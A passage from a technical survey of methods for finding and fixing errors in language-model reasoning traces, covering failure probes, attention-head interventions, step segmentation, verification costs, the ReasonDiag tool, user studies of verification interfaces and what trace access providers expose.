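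The probe also doesn't locate the error. On the pen trace, it could predict that $71.60 is wrong, but not that the mistake is in step 2. Newer methods try to locate the error. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) uses labelled steps to build a score from activations, then trains a second model to reproduce the score without labels, aiming to find the first error in a single pass. To detect factual errors, *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) averages the activations over a step's tokens and tracks how the average changes from layer to layer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) looks for the first step after which the model can no longer recover. This step may come later than the first error.

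Like CRV, failure probes transferred poorly. The probe that scored 0.87 on GSM8K scored 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU, which covers many subjects. It scored only 0.60 on GSM8K itself when the prompt no longer required the "Step" format, so it depends on how the model sets out its solutions.

### Re-checking only when failure looks likely

A failure probe can still decide when a model should check its work. Sun and colleagues compared interventions that they applied to every solution with the same interventions applied only when the probe predicted failure, which happened in 12.3% of cases. In four of them, the program inserted text just before the final answer, either starting another step or adding a sentence such as "Wait, let me double check." In the other two, it changed the activations in five layers to move the model away from the state in which it normally finishes. The table gives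 the change in GSM8K accuracy in percentage points:

| Intervention | Every solution | Predicted failures only |
|---|---|---|
| start another step | −1.59 | +0.91 |
| "Check" sentence | −11.70 | +0.23 |
| "Wait" sentence | −30.50 | −0.68 |
| "Hmm" sentence | −36.00 | −0.61 |
| change activations in the last five layers | +0.45 | +0.76 |
| change activations in five middle layers | +0.38 | +0.76 |

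The paper emphasizes gains of up to 35.4 points over intervening every time. The largest gain came with the "Hmm" sentence, but the model still did slightly worse than with no intervention. The gains over no intervention are all below one point.

Among the solutions that the probe flagged, starting another step corrected 26 of the 90 wrong ones and made 14 right ones wrong, for a net gain of 12 of the 1,319 test questions. If the probe flagged 12.3% of those questions, or about 162, then about 72 of the flagged solutions were right. The extra step therefore corrected 29% of the flagged solutions that were wrong and made 19% of the right ones wrong. At these rates, it raises accuracy only if more than about 40% of the flagged solutions are wrong. About 56% were wrong here, but the share could easily fall below 40% if the probe transfers badly to another task.

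The same trade-off limited Thought-ICS when the model had to judge its own answers. A probe can assess an answer without the model writing another check, but the model still has to find and fix the mistake.

Sun and colleagues also tried intervening at every step boundary. They averaged the activations of correct solutions at each step j to get a reference point μⱼ, and measured how far the current state zⱼ was from it:

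deviation = ‖zⱼ − μⱼ‖

If the deviation at one step, or the total so far, exceeded a threshold, the program moved the state part of the way back towards the reference. Accuracy rose from 75.44% to 83.04% on problems that took six steps and from 67.69% to 75.38% on those that took seven, but hardly changed on problems with five steps or fewer. The gains come from few problems, since the percentages correspond to 13 more correct answers out of 171 and 5 more out of 65. A step with a large deviation also isn't necessarily wrong, because an unusual but valid solution could be just as far from the average.

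### Attention heads that promote wrong tokens

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) began their analysis with individual tokens in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*. They studied seven tasks that repeat one simple operation many times. In one task, a coin starts heads up and fifty people in turn either flip it or leave it alone. The model follows a fixed template and writes one line per person, so the researchers could sort the first error in each trace by its position in the line.

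The errors clustered at a few kinds of position. On the coin problem, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors were writing the wrong person's name. When the model multiplied a three-digit number by a six-digit one, 96.3% of its errors were choosing the wrong digit or shifting a result by the wrong number of places. Across the seven tasks, one or two of the five to nine possible kinds of error made up 52% to 100% of this model's mistakes. These errors also accounted for most of the decline in accuracy as the problems grew longer.

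To find the cause, the team collected ten wrong and ten correct predictions at the same kind of position. They switched off each attention head in turn by setting its output to zero and measured the change in the probability of the token the model had chosen:

effect = P(token) − P(token with the head switched off)

Suppose the model in the pen trace gives 74, the wrong token, a probability of 0.6 and 72 a probability of 0.3. If switching off one head changes these to 0.1 and 0.8, the head has an effect of 0.5 on the wrong token, and the model will probably write 72 without it.

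Some heads in the early layers were needed for any sensible prediction. Apart from these, the heads that supported wrong tokens, which the paper calls erroneous processing heads, were almost entirely different from those that supported correct ones. On the coin problem, switching off any one of four erroneous processing heads raised the probability of the right name by about 0.6 on average. *Thought Anchors*, by contrast, switched off hundreds of heads at once.

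Heads in later layers, which pass the answer on to the output, carried signals for both the wrong token and the right one. In two of these heads, the wrong token had an average rank of 2.5 among all tokens in the vocabulary, and the right one 4.3. So the right name was usually available inside the network when the model wrote the wrong one. This fits the finding that models can often perform an operation correctly in isolation after failing at it in a trace.

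### Switching heads off during generation

Li and colleagues turned this finding into a method that runs while the model writes, called Test-time Correction of Reasoning (TCR):

1. A program measures the entropy of each next-token prediction, which is high when the model is undecided. It intervenes if the entropy exceeds 0.3.
2. A small language model reads the text so far and ranks eight to ten candidate heads by how likely switching them off is to correct the token.
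3. The program switches off each of the top three heads separately and takes a majority vote among the three predictions.
4. The model continues from the chosen token with all its heads switched on again.

The small model was trained on errors from five of the seven tasks. On errors from the other two, it picked a head that corrected the token 36% to 82% of the time, depending on the model being repaired. Picking at random from the candidate heads succeeded 19% to 32% of the time.

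The next table gives average accuracy over the seven tasks. In the last column, an oracle told the program exactly where the errors were.

| Model | Unchanged | TCR | TCR with known error positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7 | 48.5 | 60.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5 | 43.9 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.1 | 64.5 | 69.2 |

The paper gives 61.3 for the first figure in the last column, but the seven scores average 60.9. Qwen3-8B already solved most of the problems, and TCR raised its average only from 80.5% to 82.1%.

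For Qwen2.5-7B, TCR achieved about a third of the gain possible with known error positions. The entropy threshold probably explains much of the gap. The model's wrong tokens had an average entropy of 0.07 to 0.24, depending on the task, which means many would not have triggered an intervention. A threshold low enough to catch them would also trigger more interventions on harmless choices of wording.

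Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the same errors, with the right tokens as targets at those positions, raised its average to 43.9%, compared with 48.5% for TCR.

Outside these repetitive tasks, the effect was small. On Big-GSM, a set of word problems that need more steps than those in GSM8K, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 54.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 52.5% to 53.9% for Phi-3. On three of the original tasks, the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and its traces became 14% shorter. For this test, the researchers chose a separate head for each task using wrong answers from that task, so the result doesn't show that the same heads would help elsewhere.

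### Reading a step and changing a token

These methods often use one unit to find an error and another to change what the model does:

| Method | Where it reads | What it judges | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | last token of a step | the step | one feature, in two examples |
| failure probe | end of the solution | the final answer | inserted text or activations before the answer |
| correction towards the average path | each step boundary | distance from correct solutions | activations at the boundary |
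| TCR | every token | the model's uncertainty about that token | one attention head at a time, for one token |

CRV classifies a whole step, but it builds its graph from the network's state at a single token. Part of the signal is detectable before the model writes the step. Building the graph at the end of the previous step instead lowered AUROC from 92.47 to 85.95 on arithmetic and from 75.87 to 68.66 on Boolean expressions. On GSM8K, AUROC stayed almost the same, at 70.32 compared with 70.17, so the signal there may reflect how difficult the upcoming step is for the model more than a fault in carrying it out.

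TCR reads and acts at single tokens, but it switches off a head instead of replacing the token. Li and colleagues compared the two methods by blocking the model's top-ranked token so that it generated another. This helped slightly on the coin problem but clearly lowered accuracy on multiplication and on a task about following file-system commands. One likely reason is that blocking a token does harm whenever that token was right. Switching off a head often leaves a correct prediction unchanged, so it does less damage when the intervention is in the wrong place. This advantage matters less when the location is certain, as in the experiments that found critical tokens with rollouts.

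Researchers can therefore choose separately where to look for evidence, how much text a verdict covers and what to change, but a strict contrast between token and step combines these choices. In the pen trace, a detector could flag step 2 after the model has written it. A program could then search only the few tokens in that step for the doubtful one, return to the position just before 74 and switch off an attention head that promotes 74, leaving "36 × 2 =" in place.

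## Tools, costs and access that each unit requires

Flagging step 2 of the pen trace requires the text, a rule for dividing it into steps and a verifier. Switching off the attention head that promotes the 74 also requires the model's weights. The choice of unit therefore affects how much software a researcher has to build, how much computation they have to pay for and which models the method works with.

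### The parts of a working system

Besides a verifier, a system may need a segmenter to cut the trace into steps, a claim splitter to separate the statements within a step, and a premise extractor. Methods that use rollouts also need to store the branching traces, including where each continuation left the original, its content and the answer it reached.

| Unit | Tools | Model access | Main failure |
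|---|---|---|---|
| token | rollout program, store of branches, answer checker | token probabilities and continuation from any prefix | high cost, and many influential tokens are not errors |
| step | segmenter, verifier | text to find errors, continuation from a prefix to resample | the verifier names a later step than the first error |
| claim | segmenter, claim splitter, verifier | text | false alarms add up over many checks |
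| dependency | segmenter, premise extractor, verifier, program that follows the links | text | one wrong verdict or link mislabels later steps |
| block | segmenter, grouping rule, verifier | text | the verdict does not say which step is wrong |
| subgoal | model that states the aims, verifier that compares them with the problem | text to find errors, continuation from a prefix to redo steps | a missing subgoal leaves no text to check |
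| activations at a token or step | labelled traces, probe or transcoders | weights | poor transfer to other tasks |

Errors in each part carry over to the next. Fang and colleagues consider premise extraction fragile in loosely structured prose, which is one reason they prefer blocks there. Blocks also need fewer verifier calls. Skipping sentences that assert nothing reduces calls too. In the traces labelled for *When the Chain Breaks*, 1,171 of 2,030 sentences contained a checkable claim, so a perfect filter would remove 42% of the checks.

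### Deciding where a step ends

The segmenter that needs the least compute is a punctuation rule. Many programs split the trace at every blank line, because reasoning models tend to leave one between thoughts. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) splits only where the blank line follows the end of a sentence, which handles multi-line code and algebra better. The layout of a trace depends heavily on the model's training data, as *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) points out, so the same rule can produce steps of uneven size.

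A rule can also split the text at words that open a new thought, such as "Now". *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used a list of such words and merged very short pieces. On 545 traces of science problems, 91.5% of its units matched a segmentation by GPT-5 Mini, and nearly all the others were too large. In 79% of traces, at most 5% of the units were wrong, but in 13% of traces more than 10% were wrong. GPT-5 Mini also helped compile the word list, which may have raised the agreement. Each model needs its own list.

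A second model can divide the trace by meaning instead. For *SafeRBench* (2025), three experts divided 200 traces by hand. Measured against their boundaries, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored an F1 above 0.8, and GPT-4o agreed with the experts even more closely. Both did better than smaller trained classifiers. However, *Reasoning Jury* warns that a model may divide the same long trace differently each time and may change the wording as it copies the text. A program can detect rewording by removing the added markers and comparing the result with the original. It can prevent rewording by numbering the sentences and asking the model only for the numbers of those that begin new steps.

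In the third method, the model marks the end of each step as it writes, as in Thought-ICS. The marks show exactly where the model ended each thought, but the method works only for new traces and can change how the model reasons. *TRACES* (2026) also describes cutting according to the model's entropy, which requires access to the model's internals and often splits steps between equations.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) labelled parts of traces by the kind of thinking they contained. In a sample of 100 traces, splitting by sentence instead of by paragraph raised the share of units with only one kind of thinking from 73.2% to 89.0%, but it also raised the average number of units to label from 111.7 to 182.3. The overall mix of thinking changed little, with the largest shift at about 6%. The choice therefore seems to matter little for statistics about whole traces, but moving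 one boundary can still change which unit contains the first error.

All these comparisons measure how well cuts agree with each other or with a set of labels, not whether a verifier finds more errors with one cut than another. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges that researchers commonly cut at blank lines but have done little to validate segmentation rules.

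### The cost of checking one trace

The figures below are for a hypothetical trace of 3,000 tokens in 100 steps, each a single sentence of 30 tokens. They are illustrative calculations, not measurements, and they exclude the problem, the instructions and anything the verifier writes.

| Method | Model calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| check the whole trace once | 1 | 3,000 read |
| check ten blocks, each with all earlier text | 10 | 16,500 read |
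| check each step with all earlier text | 100 | 151,500 read |
| list the premises of each step in one call | 99 | about 151,500 read |
| ask about every pair of steps | 4,950 | 297,000 read |
| 100 rollouts from before each sentence | 10,000 | about 15 million generated |
| 100 rollouts from before each token | 300,000 | about 450 million generated |

The pairwise figure assumes that each call reads only the two steps in question. If every call also needs 200 tokens of instructions and background, the pairwise method reads about 1.3 million tokens, while listing premises in one call per step reads about 171,000. The rollout figures assume that each continuation is as long as the text it replaces.

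The gap between checking and rollouts is larger than the table shows, because a model can read many tokens in parallel but must generate them one after another. A server can also save and reuse its processing of text that several calls share. Measuring a sentence's influence requires continuations from before and after it, but this does not double the computation, because the continuations from after one sentence also serve as those from before the next.

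Storage grows in the same way. At four bytes per token, the branches for this trace take about 60 megabytes if the program cuts at sentences and 1.8 gigabytes if it cuts at tokens. Activations need a lot of storage even without branches. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 values per layer, saving one set of activations for every token of this trace takes nearly 800 megabytes at two bytes per value. Saving them only at the end of each step takes 26 megabytes.

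Limits on computation can determine the unit. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits traces at blank lines but merges neighbouring steps if there are more than 100. A trace with 140 steps becomes 60 single steps and 40 pairs, whether or not the paired steps belong together.

Repair takes much less compute if a verifier checks the trace first and resampling is limited to the steps it flags. If it flags step 41 of the example trace, eight continuations from just before that step take 14,400 tokens, about a thousandth of what rollouts at every sentence require. This saving depends on the verifier finding the right step.

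### ReasonDiag

*When the Chain Breaks* presents ReasonDiag, a system that combines most of these parts to help people find errors in long traces. GPT-5 labels the role of each sentence, decides whether it makes a checkable claim and lists its premises with PARC's aggregative method. For factual claims, the Loki tool searches the web for evidence. For inferences, GPT-5 translates the step and its premises into formulas, and the Z3 solver tests whether the step follows. ReasonDiag is deliberately strict, flagging a factual claim if the sources conflict or are missing, and an inference if it relies on an unstated assumption.

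The user sees three linked views. The first shows all the steps on a horizontal line. Red arcs run forward from an error to the steps that depend on it, and gray arcs run back from expressions of doubt to the steps in doubt. The second groups the steps into sections with short summaries and connects each step to its premises. Clicking on a flagged step opens the evidence against it. The third shows the original text.

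The team tested the detector on 13 DeltaBench traces in which annotators had labelled every checkable sentence, including errors the model later corrected. They compared it with two simpler prompts, adapted from BIG-Bench Mistake and DeltaBench. All three methods used GPT-5, and the scores are averages over the 13 traces.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |
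| BIG-Bench prompt | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |
| DeltaBench prompt | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.044 |

The team preferred high recall because a missed error forces the user to search the whole trace, whereas a false alarm only adds one more step to check. But at these average rates, in a trace with ten wrong sentences, ReasonDiag would flag about 26 sentences, of which eight would contain errors. The BIG-Bench prompt would flag about 15, of which six or seven would contain errors. A ReasonDiag user would therefore check 11 more sentences to find one or two more errors. ReasonDiag's recall was higher than the prompt's on seven traces, equal on three and lower on three.

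About 44% of the false alarms came from following the dependency links. In one trace, Loki treated a web source about a related but different claim as evidence against a statement about sums of consecutive integers, and ReasonDiag then flagged a run of 18 steps. These false alarms may take less work to review than the same number of unrelated ones, because a user who recognizes the first flag as a mistake can quickly dismiss the others.

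Sixteen people from a university then used ReasonDiag on a mathematics trace and a trace about baseball statistics. One mathematics student started at the final answer, which had a red outline because it depended on an error. She followed the red links back to a subtraction where the model had planned to borrow from the thousands digit but had not reduced it. In the baseball trace, a doctoral student noticed that the model first gave a player's statistics with phrases such as "but I'm not sure" and later treated them as established without new evidence.

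Participants gave ReasonDiag 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. Some found the diagrams hard to read where many links crossed, and some wanted help correcting errors as well as finding them. The paper claims that ReasonDiag works better than reading plain text, but the study had no plain-text condition. The paper also does not report how many errors participants found, so the ratings are evidence that people liked the tool but not that it made them more accurate.

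### Other interfaces for finding and editing errors

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 125 students to read solutions as plain text, highlighted steps, lines of pseudocode or a graph of values and operations. Each student judged ten short solutions to school arithmetic problems, and nine of the solutions contained a planted error.

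| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The second column is a weak measure, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. Identifying the wrong step is a better test, and the graph group did 19 percentage points better on it than the plain-text group. This doesn't prove that drawing the dependencies helped, because all three interactive formats also added a summary of the problem and consistent colours for the numbers, and the differences in judging accuracy among the three were not significant. The paper also reports the same test statistic for judging, locating and time, so at least some of its significance tests are probably wrong.

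Two further tools let users change the reasoning. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model write self-contained steps, each with tags for its goal, premises and result. A user who finds a mistake comments on that step, and the model regenerates everything after it. In an online experiment, 37 people used this format and 43 read ordinary reasoning. Each checked four answers by Llama 3.3 70B, two right and two wrong.

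The structured group rated its format as easier to use and more useful. But it judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for the other group and 50% for guessing. Only 13 of the 37 people in the structured group recognized any wrong answer, compared with 24 of the 43 in the other group. Among those who did, feedback led to a right answer in 36% of cases in the structured group and 60% in the other. The differences in judging and correcting were not statistically significant, but there is no sign that the structured format helped with either. Schröppel suggests that length may be the reason, since self-contained steps made the solutions about three times as long.

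*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Hippo, a program that draws the trace as a tree of topics. Users can add, edit, delete or regenerate parts of the tree, and the program pauses to ask about assumptions such as a travel budget. Sixteen people used both the tree and an ordinary trace that they could edit as text. They rated their control over the reasoning at 5.75 out of 7 with the tree and 4.19 with the text. They rarely edited anything unless the program asked, and one said they did not know where to start with the plain text. The tasks were personal dilemmas without a right answer, so the study does not show whether editing a tree corrects errors.

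Results look better when the edit is reliable. In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared correcting a model by describing the mistake in a further message with editing its trace directly. Their program highlights the edited passage, masks numbers elsewhere, removes most of the text after the edit and has a second model condense the result. On difficult science and mathematics questions, 54.15% of the first answers were right. One round of correction raised this to 65.18% with messages and 74.89% with edits. The condensing and masking contributed much of the gain from edits.

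In most of these tests, a program with access to reference solutions simulated the user. The results show how well the model uses corrections from someone who knows the solution, but not whether people can supply them. In a smaller comparison on 200 difficult problems, students from leading universities reached the right answer on 172 within four rounds, while the program did so on 150. The team warns that a model may follow a wrong edit and then justify it.

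Bogdan and colleagues have published an open-source viewer for exploring influence, rather than errors, in reasoning traces. It draws a trace as a graph that highlights influential sentences and uses links to show which sentences affect others.

### Access to traces, prefixes and weights

All these tools need a trace to display, but many providers show only a summary. *When the Chain Breaks* lists what seven providers exposed in March 2026, with one or two example models for each:

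| Provider | Through the programming interface (API) | In the chat application |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google | summary | summary |
| xAI | nothing | summary |
| Anthropic | raw trace | summary |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral | raw trace | raw trace |

Providers can change these rules at any time, and the rules may differ between models from the same company. The Anthropic entry covers only Claude Opus 4, and anyone relying on it should check the company's current documentation first.

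ReasonDiag can still check a summary that contains enough steps, but a summary is a poor substitute for the trace. A summary of the pen trace might state only that the model calculated the price of the goods and then applied the discount, leaving out the 74 that the checker needs to find. The summary might also contain an error that the original reasoning doesn't.

Resampling requires access to the raw trace and a model that can take a partial trace and continue it as its own unfinished reasoning. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this because they control the whole input, and most of the resampling experiments on long traces used such models. With a hosted model, it depends on whether the provider lets users supply the beginning of the model's reasoning.

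Interactive tools usually work around this by putting the steps they keep into a new prompt. The model then reads those steps as part of its instructions, so it may not continue as it would have from the original prefix. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that a model could repeat its old mistake if the new prompt looked too much like the first attempt, so their program rewrites the text. Thought-ICS needs only ordinary prompts.

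Critical-token methods that compare likely alternatives need the model's token probabilities, which a provider may limit or withhold. Probes, transcoders and interventions on attention heads need the model's weights, so outside researchers can't use them on closed models, even if the provider shows the complete trace.

Even a complete trace may omit what drove the answer, such as the professor's hint in the experiment by Macar and colleagues. A verifier might find a faulty argument in the trace, but it could not identify the hint as the cause. Comparing runs with and without the hint reveals its influence, but only because the experimenters knew what to remove. Such omissions matter more for overseeing a model than for repairing a solution, since a sound derivation of $69.80 is correct whatever led the model to write it.
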